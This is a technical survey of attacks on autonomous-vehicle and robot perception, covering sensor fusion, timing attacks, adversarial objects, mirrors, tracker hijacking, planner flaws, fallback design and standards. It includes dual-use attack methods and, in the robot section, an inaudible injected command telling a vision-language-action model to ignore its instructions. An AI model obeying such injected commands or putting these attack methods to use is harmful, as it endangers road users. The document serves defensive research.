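A simple rule is to accept an object if at least k of the n sensors detect it. To inject a phantom, an attacker has to fool k sensors. To remove a real object, the attacker has to fool n − k + 1, so that fewer than k still detect it. With three sensors, the choices are:

| Rule | Sensors to fool for injection | Sensors to fool for removal |
|---|---|---|
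| Accept any detection | 1 | 3 |
| Require two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Require all three | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers add up to n + 1. A stricter rule therefore makes injection harder and removal easier by the same amount, and only adding sensors makes both harder. An attacker who can fool f sensors fails at both only if n is at least 2f + 1, the same condition as for the median. Many systems fuse just a camera and a LiDAR, so one of the two attacks requires fooling only one sensor. The LiDAR detectors in *ATLAS* showed a similar trade-off within one type of sensor.

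A designer worried about phantoms can't simply require two sensors to agree, because that would miss more real pedestrians even in normal driving. If each sensor independently misses 5% of pedestrians, a system that requires both to agree misses almost 10%, while one that accepts a detection from either misses 0.25%.

Hand-written fusion rules at least make this choice visible. Learned fusion hides it in the network's weights. Suppose a model accepts an object when

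w_C c + w_L l > t,

where c and l are the camera's and LiDAR's confidence, from 0 to 1. With both weights at 0.6, a threshold t of 0.5 accepts any confident detection, and a threshold of 1 requires both. With a camera weight of 0.2, a LiDAR weight of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the LiDAR decides alone. The camera can neither block a phantom nor save a pedestrian whom the LiDAR has missed. A real network has millions of weights, whose effect changes with the scene, so developers have to find out what rule it follows by disturbing one sensor at a time.

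### Finding the dominant sensor

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues present an attack called DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. It delays data so that the fusion software combines a new frame from one sensor with an old frame from another. The table shows scores for cars, where higher is better. The delay is one frame for the two detectors and three frames for the tracker.

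| Model | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion, detection | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | 82.1 | 22.1 | 81.3 | 81.3 |

Both detectors rely mainly on LiDAR, while the tracker relies mainly on the camera. In a car that used MVXNet and MMF-JDT together, an attacker could disturb the LiDAR to break detection or the camera to break tracking.

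The scores probably overstate how many cars the detectors lost. If the vehicle carrying the sensor is moving at 30 miles per hour, a scan one-tenth of a second old puts a parked car 1.3 metres from its current position relative to that vehicle. For a car four metres long, the old and new boxes overlap by about 51%. The usual rule for cars in the KITTI dataset requires 70%, so a detector can find the car and still score a miss. It is also odd that delays of up to five frames hurt BEVFusion no more than a delay of one, and that the tracker's score hardly changed when both sensors were equally late, although its position data were out of date.

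Zhou and colleagues tested whether one sensor dominates in five models that fuse cameras with radar. They applied preset corruptions to one sensor at a time in the nuScenes driving data. The table shows how performance changed under the strongest vertical motion blur and two kinds of radar corruption.

| Model and measure | Front camera blurred | 70% of radar points removed | Radar distances off by 200% |
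|---|---|---|---|
| CRN, detection score | −25% | −3% | −8% |
| RADIANT, detection score | −25% | −3% | −4% |
| RC-PDA, depth error | +175% | +4% | +21% |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | +412% | +3% | +13% |
| DORN, depth error | +333% | +2% | +17% |

The 25% loss may understate the damage, because Zhou and colleagues altered only the front camera's images and the nuScenes car has six cameras. Seven of their eight camera corruptions lowered RADIANT's score to almost the same value, about 0.27. If the score covers all six cameras, that remaining 0.27 probably comes from the other five, and radar recovered almost nothing in front of the car.

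The way these detectors use radar would explain that. They commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This discards false echoes, but also real echoes from a pedestrian the camera has missed. The small effect of the radar attacks is therefore weak evidence that fusion provides security, because a sensor with so little influence would also help little when the other sensors fail.

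### One object that hides from camera and LiDAR

An attacker can use a single object to fool both a camera and a LiDAR, because the object's shape affects both its appearance in the camera image and the positions of its LiDAR points. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to design traffic cones, benches and toy cars that both kinds of detector miss.

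They placed the objects digitally in 100 recorded road scenes and counted an attack as successful only if the camera model and the LiDAR model both missed the object. When both miss it, no hand-written fusion rule can recover the object, even one that accepts a detection from either model. The attack succeeded in at least 91% of scenes for every object and every pair of models, and in all scenes for the cone. The models detected the normal versions of the objects every time. Objects designed for one pair of models also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time.

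In a driving simulation, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road, the researchers tested the attack only against LiDAR, using a 3D-printed cube that the detector found in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. They tested both sensors together only in a laboratory, using a small-scale cone on a printed road, and both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions.

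Cao and colleagues then tried several defences:

| Defence | Attack success rate with the defence |
|---|---|
| Median smoothing of the sensor data (cone) | 66% |
| Retraining the camera model on attacked examples (bench) | 69% |
| A shortened form of adversarial training | 95% |

None of these defences reduced the detection of normal objects, but the attack still works two times out of three, so it is not under control. The researchers also did not test attackers who adapt to the defences. They suggest adding radar, or adding cameras and LiDARs at other positions so that one shape has to fool them from several angles at once. Shape affects radar echoes too, so radar would help only if its detector is harder to fool. They tested neither idea, and their results do not cover learned fusion.

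### False points that match a real car

Some attacks corrupt only the LiDAR and rely on a correct camera detection to support the false data. Khan and colleagues mention "frustum attacks", in which the false data remain consistent across the two sensors. A frustum is the wedge of space that corresponds to a box in the camera image. False LiDAR points anywhere in a real car's wedge, whether in front of the car or behind it, appear inside that car's box.

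Late fusion typically accepts a match if the two boxes overlap enough. A phantom the same size as the real car appears larger if it is closer and smaller if it is farther away. When the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the overlap is

(D_near / D_far)²,

where D_near and D_far are the distances of the nearer and farther object. With a threshold of 50%, a real car 20 metres away can therefore support a phantom anywhere between 14 and 28 metres. Raising the threshold to 70% narrows this range to between 17 and 24 metres, but it also breaks more genuine matches when calibration is slightly off or something partly hides the car.

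This attack defeats an agreement rule even though one of the two sensors works correctly, because both sensors detect a car and the rule doesn't check whether they place it at the same distance. Radar or a stereo camera could provide a second distance measurement.

A coordinated attack would deceive the camera as well. In the simulation described earlier, Khan and colleagues propose combining an infrared projection for the camera with spoofed LiDAR points. The detector, PointPillars, gave the phantom pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is a single example, and the same paper lists PointPillars among the LiDAR-only algorithms. Without a test that falsified only the LiDAR data, there is no way to tell whether the camera half of the attack contributed anything.

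### Mirrors

Mirrors can deceive two sensors without any coordination. A LiDAR places a reflected object straight behind the mirror, so if the mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR and the object is 7 metres from the mirror, the object appears 12 metres away.

Yahia and colleagues tested this on a Kia Soul running an older version of Autoware with a LiDAR-only detector. With their largest mirror array, the system detected a nonexistent vehicle with 74% confidence. Driving itself at 8 km/h, the car stopped for phantom objects before or during a turn. In the removal tests, a mirror made a traffic cone four metres ahead vanish from the point cloud at every angle tried, and the car's map marked the space as free. This is more deceptive than a gap in the scan because the redirected beams return plausible measurements of the ground.

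The researchers outline one defence, a monitor that compares LiDAR detections with those of a camera or radar. They assume that the phantom is visible only to the LiDAR, which is doubtful for an ordinary mirror because mirrors also reflect visible light. A camera mounted near the LiDAR would capture the reflected object in almost the same direction, and an image detector may well report a car reflected in a mirror.

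A thermal camera is a better check because it detects the heat surfaces give off. In the researchers' tests, the mirror in the removal attack appeared as a cool rectangle against warm asphalt, and the place where the LiDAR detected a phantom vehicle was no warmer than the road around it. Hot weather reduces this contrast, and thermal cameras' low resolution makes small or distant mirrors hard to find.

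### Frames from different moments

DejaVu works even when the sensors rely on different physical principles, because fusion software pairs their frames by timestamp. Each frame is genuine, so checks for implausible density or missing shadows do not detect the attack.

The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a remotely exploitable flaw or a supplier. From there, they can disturb the shared clock, make a compromised sensor computer attach false timestamps, or impersonate a sensor and send old frames with new timestamps. Shahriar and colleagues simulated the last of these on Autoware with a delayed LiDAR. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle, where network delays vary and are harder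 to control.

Their main proposed defence is for each sensor's hardware to sign its timestamps and number its frames, and for the system to use several independent time sources. As with signed images, this should stop an impersonator but not a compromised sensor computer. Several time sources are needed because correctly working sensors will sign wrong times if their shared clock is wrong.

Shahriar and colleagues also suggest comparing the sensor data with the vehicle's motion. On a straight road at constant speed, this may not reveal a delay, because each late scan still differs from the previous one by the right distance. The delay becomes detectable when the car turns. If the car turns at 20° per second, a scan that is a tenth of a second late is off by 2°, which shifts an object 40 metres away by 1.4 metres. Software could look for the time shift that best aligns the turning in the LiDAR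 data with the turning measured by the inertial unit. If it finds a delay, it can correct for it or give the LiDAR less weight. The researchers tested none of these defences.

### How much harder fusion makes an attack

Fusion seems to make attacks harder. When Cao and colleagues dented a cone at random by about as much as their designed shape, both sensors missed it in only 8% of scenes. Their attack needed careful optimisation and full knowledge of both models, at least for the pair it was designed to fool. The combined infrared and LiDAR attack would need two devices aligned in space and synchronised to within tens of milliseconds.

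Researchers have studied these attacks far less than attacks on single sensors. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attack fused systems, and only four of those corrupt several sensors in a coordinated way. Khan and colleagues blame the cost of the experiments and a common belief that redundancy is secure in itself. Papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as a remedy without testing whether it works.

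The best evidence would come from testing the same attacker, with the same resources, against a car with fusion and a car without it. None of the fusion studies in this section makes that comparison. The camera-radar study, for example, has no camera-only baseline, so it can't show whether adding radar made the blur less harmful. It also used preset corruptions, and an optimised radar attack might do more damage.

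### Guarantees for fused data

For a single quantity such as distance, designers can prove that fusion limits the damage from corrupted sensors. Each sensor reports an interval that contains the true distance if the sensor is working properly. The software assumes that at most f of the n sensors are corrupted, and finds every distance that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. If that assumption holds, the true distance is among them, because every uncorrupted sensor's interval contains it.

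Suppose the LiDAR reports 30.2 to 30.6 metres, the radar 29 to 31, and a corrupted camera 10 to 14. At least two intervals cover the range from 30.2 to 30.6, so the false reading has no effect. A cleverer attacker would make the camera report 26 to 29.2, which overlaps the edge of the radar's interval. The software then has two candidate ranges and can only place the car between 29 and 30.6 metres away. This makes the answer less precise, but the attacker cannot exclude the true distance. A planner that assumes the nearest possible distance brakes about a metre early. The proof fails if the sensors are measuring different objects, as in a frustum attack.

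Learned fusion needs a different kind of proof. One option is to run the model many times, each time on a small random sample of pixels and LiDAR points, and take the majority answer. If a share q of the samples contains nothing that the attacker changed, the attack can change at most 1 − q of the answers. For a yes-or-no question, a correct answer is therefore safe if it wins more than

0.5 + (1 − q)

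of the votes on clean data. Unlike the 2f + 1 condition, this allows the attacker to corrupt both sensors at once.

If the attacker controls 1% of the LiDAR points and 0.1% of the pixels, and each sample has 10 points and 100 pixels, q is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The correct answer then needs more than 68% of the votes. But ten points are too few to show a pedestrian, and with 200 points per sample, q falls to about 0.12 and there is no guarantee. Blur changes nearly every pixel, so it reduces q to almost zero whatever the sample size. Proofs of this kind suit small, local changes better than the attacks in this section. Cao and colleagues did not test certified defences in 2021 because the methods available then covered only small digital changes to images.

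### Counting independent sensors

Here, n should be the number of sensor groups that do not fail together, which depends on the attack. A camera and a LiDAR may count as one sensor against a mirror, and a thermal camera as a second. Every sensor in the car may count as one against a false shared clock. Six cameras of the same model are useful for seeing in all directions but add little protection against a pattern that works on all of them.

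Adding sensors that work on different physical principles gives more protection than adding sensors of the same kind. The processing of their data also needs to be partly independent. Each sensor could have its own detector, running on a separate computer, and a local clock to check against the shared one. If all the data pass through one fusion network on one processor, an attacker who compromises that processor does not have to deceive any sensor.

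No single sensor should determine the system's output on its own. Developers can train a fusion model with one sensor's data randomly missing, so that it learns to use the others, and keep a separate detection path for each sensor. Zhou and colleagues propose a design that includes both, but they have not yet tested it. Their design also predicts the current scene from earlier frames. When two sensors disagree, this prediction may show which one has changed. A basic acceptance test would disable each sensor in turn and measure how many pedestrians the system still detects.

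Radar alone may never pass that test. Its resolution is so coarse that, when the camera and LiDAR are not working, the car may detect an object ahead but be unable to distinguish a pedestrian from a rubbish bin.

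## Safe responses, recovery and monitoring in service

A car can detect everything on the road correctly and still respond badly. Some attacks target the stages after detection, where software tracks objects, predicts their paths and plans the car's next move. The response to an alarm can also go wrong, for instance if the car stops where the driver behind does not expect it to.

### Hijacking the tracker

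A tracker usually starts a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after R frames without a match. In the stop sign tests by Wang and colleagues, this memory kept the car safe. Tracker hijacking exploits this memory. For a few frames, an adversarial patch on the back of a car suppresses the car's bounding box and produces a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the existing track and calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the patch stops working, the track keeps drifting, and the correct box is soon too far away to match it.

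Suppose a camera records 30 frames per second, H is 6 and R is 60. The false track then lasts for two seconds after the attack. At a false sideways speed of 1 metre per second, it drifts 2 metres, which is enough to make a parked car appear to be in the lane. The real car gets a new track after 0.2 seconds, so an attacker who wants a collision has to keep the patch working until it is too late to brake. Reducing R would make false tracks disappear sooner, but the tracker would also lose a pedestrian behind a van sooner.

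*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) introduced the technique and reported nearly 100% success in digital tests after attacking three frames on average, compared with at most 25% for attacks aimed only at the detector. However, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, found the earlier method only about a quarter as effective as their own, which succeeded 98.1% of the time across four detectors and four trackers. With a printed patch on a real car, their attack succeeded 77.5% of the time. In simulations with Apollo, it caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 81.3% of cases. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

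A plausibility check could catch the crudest version of the attack, in which a car appears to reach a sideways speed of 1 metre per second within three frames. That implies an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres allow. Spreading the shift over 15 frames reduces the acceleration to a plausible 2 metres per second squared, but the patch then has to work for longer. A planner that also receives raw LiDAR points, as Autoware's does, could still stop for a car whose track has drifted away from its true position.

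### Driving a path that misleads the predictor

An attacker can also deceive the prediction stage simply by driving. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculated small changes to a car's path that make a predictor forecast a lane change when the car is going straight. The victim may then brake to let it in. The researchers measured the error in a chosen direction as

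D = (1/L) Σₜ (pₜ − sₜ) · r,

where L is the number of predicted positions, pₜ the predicted position at time t, sₜ the real one and r an arrow of length 1 pointing, for example, to the left. An ordinary average error would count a forecast that is too far ahead as equal to one that is too far left, though only the second suggests a lane change.

The altered path could differ from the original by at most 1 metre, which keeps a 1.7-metre-wide car inside a 3.7-metre lane. The car's speed and acceleration also had to stay within the range of normal driving. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the attack increased the prediction error by about 150%. In 62.2% of cases, the predicted path shifted by more than half a lane.

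The attack paths changed acceleration unusually often, so the researchers tried smoothing the paths and adding random variations to the training data. These measures cut the error under attack by 28%. If the normal error is 1 metre, the attack raises it to about 2.5 metres and the defence brings it down to 1.8. The tests used recorded traffic, whereas a real attacker would have to predict the surrounding traffic and follow the calculated path precisely. *AdvDO* (2022) reports that one car's path can also distort the forecasts for vehicles around it.

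### Roadside objects that stop a planner

Some planners stop for harmless objects that the car has detected correctly. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents PlanFuzz, a testing tool for finding such cases. It starts with a rule about normal driving, for example that objects outside the lane should not make a car abandon its route. It then generates arrangements of boxes, parked bicycles and other vehicles that meet the rule's conditions, measures how close each one comes to changing the planner's decision, and varies the closest ones further.

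PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could make it abandon a necessary manoeuvre, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

One common cause is a fixed safety margin. The planner adds the margin to the edge of every roadside object and calculates the free space between the left limit l and the right limit r. If

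r − l < w,

where w is the car's width, it treats the lane as blocked. Objects on both sides can trigger this even if they are outside the lane and the car would fit easily. In a simulation with two cardboard boxes, a car running Autoware was still waiting after 30 minutes, and the code contained nothing that would have made it move again. The team also drove a real car past a box and a bin and ran Autoware on the recorded data. The software detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

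In another case, Apollo waited at an empty junction because it treated parked bicycles as traffic that had arrived first. A third flaw let a following car prevent a lane change. These software versions are old, so the particular flaws may be gone, but the underlying problem is harder to remove because eight of the nine flaws came from cautious settings, and relaxing those could cause collisions. The ninth was probably a programming error. Wan and colleagues suggest reducing the margin at low speed, when a car needs less room, but they did not test this.

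An anomaly detector for sensor data would not help here, because nothing is wrong with the data. Remote assistance may not help either. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that was delayed for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that did not block the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and staff had to drive to the scene.

### From alarm to recovery

When a sensor check raises an alarm, the software can rarely identify the cause. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same failure. The response should therefore depend on which information the car has lost, not on whether someone attacked it.

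The mildest response is to ignore the suspect sensor or give it less weight. Ignoring a LiDAR also discards its correct measurements and leaves an attacker one fewer sensor to fool, so it is better to distrust only the affected part of its field of view. The software should mark that part as unknown, because treating missing data as free space would let a removal attack hide an obstacle.

If the car's position is in doubt, inertial sensors can take over for a short time. A constant acceleration error b causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.05 metres per second squared, the position error reaches 29 centimetres after 3.4 seconds, which can be enough for the car to leave its lane. Wheel sensors and lane markings can extend this time if the attack does not affect them too.

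The system can also hand over to a simpler controller that only keeps the lane and brakes for obstacles. Engineers can verify its few rules much more thoroughly than a full planner. If the range of reliable perception has shrunk, the car should slow down until its stopping distance fits within that range:

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D.

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the braking deceleration and D the distance at which the remaining sensors reliably detect a pedestrian. With a reaction time of half a second, braking at 6 metres per second squared and a D of 12 metres, the car can travel at no more than 21 miles per hour. If no reliable sensors remain, it has to stop.

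Suppose an attacker floods the LiDAR of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, but the camera and radar still work. A sensible sequence of responses might look like this.

| Time | Event and response | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A check flags one LiDAR scan. The car saves its raw data but drives on normally. | 30 mph |
| 0.2 s | The third flagged scan in a row raises an alarm. The software marks the affected sector as unknown, accepts any camera or radar detection there and starts to slow. | 30 mph |
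| 2.2 s | The car can now stop within the 12 metres that the camera and radar cover reliably. | 21 mph |
| 5 s | The LiDAR data look normal again. The car stays slow and deletes tracks that only the LiDAR supported during the attack. | 21 mph |
| 8 s | After 30 normal scans that agree with the other sensors, the software trusts the LiDAR again and the car speeds up. | 21 mph, rising |

The weak point is the slowing phase. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes two seconds to reach a speed its remaining sensors can handle and covers 23 metres in that time. Braking twice as hard halves both figures but gives the driver behind less time to react. Restoring trust in the sensor deliberately takes longer than raising the alarm. If three normal scans were enough to restore trust, an attacker could switch the laser on and off and make the car accelerate between bursts.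 If the alarm lasts longer than a set time, or the camera fails as well, the car should look for a safe place to stop.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring recovery by introducing faults and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. This would reveal a fallback that works only when the car is on an empty road.

### Safety controllers that receive false objects

Many cars have an automatic emergency brake as a last safeguard. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested what happens when this brake receives false data. They combined a LiDAR detector, a simple tracker and two controllers in a driving simulator. The emergency brake activates when the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, falls below 1.2 seconds. The second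 controller, adaptive cruise control, keeps a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car in front.

Ganiuly and colleagues altered the detector's output to imitate the errors caused by attacks with laser beams or specially shaped objects, rather than simulating the attacks themselves. They ran each of six traffic scenarios 120 times without these errors and report no collisions in the four scenarios they list.

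| Error in the detector's output | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Car ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 s (motorway) | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Phantom obstacle appears (motorway) | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distances 20% too long (motorway) | Braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Object flickers between frames | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The collisions happened after the missing car had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels 19 metres in that time. A tracker that keeps tracking an object through short gaps in detection, as Autoware's does, might have prevented many of these crashes. Of the phantom objects that caused emergency braking, 72.6% lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

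These percentages need confirmation because the study does not name its simulator and one of its baseline figures is puzzling. The shortest time to collision in normal driving was 1.6 seconds, yet a brake with a 1.2-second threshold intervened in 6.1% of the runs. Errors in the detector's estimates might explain this, but the study does not discuss it.

An emergency braking controller can work correctly and still fail to brake if the obstacle is missing from its list of detected objects, because it has no distance from which to calculate a time to collision. A proof that the controller always stops in time therefore holds only if the list is correct.

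The safeguard therefore needs its own route from the sensor to the brakes, for example a radar with a separate computer. Radar's coarse resolution matters less for this task, since the safeguard can brake without identifying the kind of obstacle ahead. But the radar still has to distinguish an obstacle in the lane from a sign beside or above the lane, or the safeguard will cause false stops.

### When triggering the alarm is the attack

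If every alarm stops the car, an attacker can block a road without fooling the perception system. Crude laser noise that any detector would catch is enough. Malware that cuts off a LiDAR's data, as in the test by Hallyburton and Pajic, has the same effect.

False alarms make automatic stops dangerous even without an attacker. In the earlier example of a fleet with 99 real and about 10,000 false alarms per million hours, suppose one emergency stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision. Stopping for every alarm would then cause about 20 collisions, so it would reduce crashes overall only if it prevented more than 20 of those that the 99 attacks might cause. If the cars slowed gently instead and only one alarm in 10,000 led to a collision, responding to every alarm would cause about one collision.

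| Response | Limit of its protection | What an attacker gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Give one sensor less weight | Fails if the other sensors are also wrong | One sensor fewer to fool |
| Use inertial sensors for position | A few seconds before drift matters | A limited time in which the car cannot correct its position |
| Switch to a simple controller | Only as good as the controller's own sensors | A car that cannot complete difficult manoeuvres |
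| Slow down | Still needs some reliable perception | Delay and congestion |
| Stop in the lane | None against traffic from behind | A blocked road |

Ganiuly and colleagues measured three milder responses. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. Limiting how quickly the braking force can change eliminated repeated braking in 78.5% of affected runs. Slowing down when detections became unstable lowered the motorway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but lengthened journeys by 6.8%. The last result is the most encouraging because it shows a large safety gain without stopping the vehicle. The three-frame rule is less secure than its result suggests, because most of the phantoms in the study were very brief and an attacker can keep one in place for longer.

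When a car is attacked from the roadside, it is usually better to continue slowly and stop farther on, as long as some sensors remain reliable. A roadside attacker can reach only a limited stretch of road, and a car travelling at 21 miles per hour crosses a 100-metre stretch in about 11 seconds. If the car stops there, it stays within the attacker's reach, and the alarm may never clear.

Researchers often treat stopping as the less serious outcome. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes a frozen car as a low-severity disruption and a car that leaves the road or its route as a severe one. That is reasonable on a quiet street, but Wan and colleagues point out that a sudden stop on a motorway exit can cause a crash, and that a blocked road outside a fire station can delay an emergency crew.

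### Models that turn sensor data directly into actions

End-to-end driving models leave fewer places to insert a check, but most still have ordinary software between the model and the wheels. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) showed how much this software matters in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. With access to each model's parameters, they tested three complete driving systems against adversarial patches placed on the road in the CARLA driving simulator.

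Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three systems. Random noise of the same size had no effect on the system the researchers examined most closely. Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane changed the models' planned paths, but all failed at first. In one system, TCP, a rule replaced the model's steering whenever its planned path pointed too far from the next GPS waypoint. The patch worked once the researchers switched this rule off. A second system, NEAT, followed the right course even without its rule, probably because of the controller that turns planned paths into steering commands.

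A simple rule outside the model stopped an attack that the model could not resist. However, the attackers could not alter the GPS data, and an attacker who could might use the rule against the car. The systems also had no comparable rule against an unnecessary stop. The study used only two locations and turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the patches easier to optimise.

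*Off the Rails* (2026) measured collisions directly. On one recorded drive, a patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two planning models and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. All these figures are multiples of one-twelfth, so the recording may have contained only about a dozen scenes, with two extra collisions for each model. The attack success rate was a poor guide to collisions, since a random pattern scored 100% on one model without changing its collision rate.

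In *AD²*, attacks on the cameras lowered the driving scores of two end-to-end systems by up to 99%, although their other sensors worked normally. The attacks did not have to affect every frame. A large drop can mean that the car drove dangerously or merely that it stopped, because the driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6² × 0.7, or about 25. A car that stops permanently after a fifth of the route without hitting anything scores 20.

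*AD²* also describes a detector that compares overlapping camera views and successive frames, and suggests that its alarm could trigger a safe halt. The detector would suit existing products because it doesn't need access to the driving model, but an automatic halt would again let an attacker cause a denial of service by setting off the alarm.

An alarm on the sensor data would miss many crashes of end-to-end driving models. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated collisions in which another road user created a dangerous situation. In 95.9% of the collisions involving the DiffusionDrive model, and 95.8% of those involving a second model, the model had detected the other road user and still crashed. These collisions were not caused by sensor attacks, but they are a strong argument for an emergency brake that does not depend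 on the model's plan.

Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models against six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, including lasers, projected images, radio interference and ultrasound. They recorded or modelled each attack's effect on the sensor, reproduced it in a simulator at three strengths, and then tested attacks on a real robot arm with two cameras and a microphone. The attackers had no inside knowledge of the models.

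All the models were vulnerable, but how vulnerable depended on the task, the attack and the design. One microphone attack caused a denial of service by adding an inaudible command for the robot to ignore its instructions and stay still. As a defence, Lu and colleagues trained the models on normal data first and then mixed in attacked examples. This made the models more robust and preserved their normal performance.

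Making a robot's vision more robust may not protect its other inputs or its actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested 17 disturbances to the robot's observations, surroundings, instructions and actions. Models made more robust to visual disturbances did not become more robust to the other kinds, and disturbances to actions did the most harm. These results favour checking the robot's movements directly. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each proposed action against physical limits before the robot carries it out. A limit on an arm's speed and force applies whatever the camera records, but it would not stop the arm from reaching for the wrong object.

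### Learning from a whole fleet

Investigators may need weeks and the raw sensor data to explain an alarm that lasted three seconds. A list of detected objects does not show whether a LiDAR point came from a real echo, and a finished image does not show which exposure a flash corrupted. The car should keep a rolling record of the raw data and save the part around each alarm, together with software versions, calibration and clock data. Signing the record makes later tampering detectable.

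Storage limits how much sensor data the car can keep. At 57,600 points per scan, ten scans per second and 16 bytes per point, thirty seconds of ordinary LiDAR points takes up about 280 megabytes. The full waveforms, with 46 million values per scan, would take up about 14 gigabytes even at one byte per value. A practical compromise is to save full waveforms only for the affected directions.

Comparing alarms across a fleet can reveal causes that one car's alarms cannot. Alarms from many cars at one place suggest a mirror, a glass façade or an attacker nearby. If one car raises alarms in many places, its sensor may be dirty, damaged or compromised. A sudden rise in alarms across the fleet after a software update suggests that the update, or malware that came with it, is the cause.

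False alarms can cluster by chance and look like an attack. Suppose 200 cars pass a place each day and each pass has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. The probability of three or more alarms there in one day is about 0.1%, so a city with 10,000 such places would have about 11 of these clusters every day. Requiring five alarms would reduce this to about one every six weeks, but would miss an attacker who targets only three or four cars. The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which they would not be in low sun or heavy rain.

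Operators should also look for harm that triggers no alarm. The planner flaws that PlanFuzz found would appear as unexplained stops, repeated requests for remote help or routes that cars often abandon. A successful removal attack might appear only as late, hard braking.

Once a pattern looks suspicious, the operator can instruct other cars to slow down near the place or avoid it, and send someone to inspect it. Closing roads automatically would let an attacker block a whole district with a few false alarms, so a person should confirm larger restrictions. If the evidence points to compromised sensor firmware, the operator may have to withdraw every car with that sensor.

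Each confirmed incident should become a permanent test. Replaying its raw data through every new software version shows whether the detectors still catch the attack, and may reveal that a new image processor or model has brought back an old weakness. Changes to planning or fallback also need testing in a simulator or on a test track, because recorded data does not change when the car brakes.

### Regulations and standards

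UN Regulation 155 legally requires vehicle manufacturers to do part of this work. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, as well as approval for each vehicle type. It must monitor vehicles in use, detect and respond to attacks, and be able to analyse attempted attacks from vehicle data. At least once a year, it must report the results to the approval authority and confirm that its protections still work.

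The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite messages, unauthorised replacement of sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. A laser aimed at a LiDAR fits the last category well. A sticker on a road sign fits it less clearly, because the camera records the sign correctly and the error occurs in the model. A cautious manufacturer would include both in its risk assessment.

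ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to do such an assessment. Engineers identify possible attacks and rate how much harm they could cause and how feasible they are. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attacker would need. Ratings can go out of date. After the LiDAR spoofing tests at 60 km/h, for example, a manufacturer should revise any rating that treats attacks on fast cars as infeasible. The standard also requires continued monitoring, management of known weaknesses and a plan for responding to incidents, but it does not prescribe particular sensor defences.

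ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI component, suitable training and test data, a reasoned argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring during operation. It mainly addresses poor performance and failures rather than deliberate attacks, so a manufacturer has to combine it with security work under ISO/SAE 21434. For example, a detector's safety argument might depend on the assumption that LiDAR points represent real objects, which the security assessment would have to justify.

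UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It also requires indicators that show during operation whether the argument still holds. For example, if the safety case assumes that the camera and LiDAR rarely miss the same pedestrian, the operator should count how often both miss one and revise the case if the number is too high.

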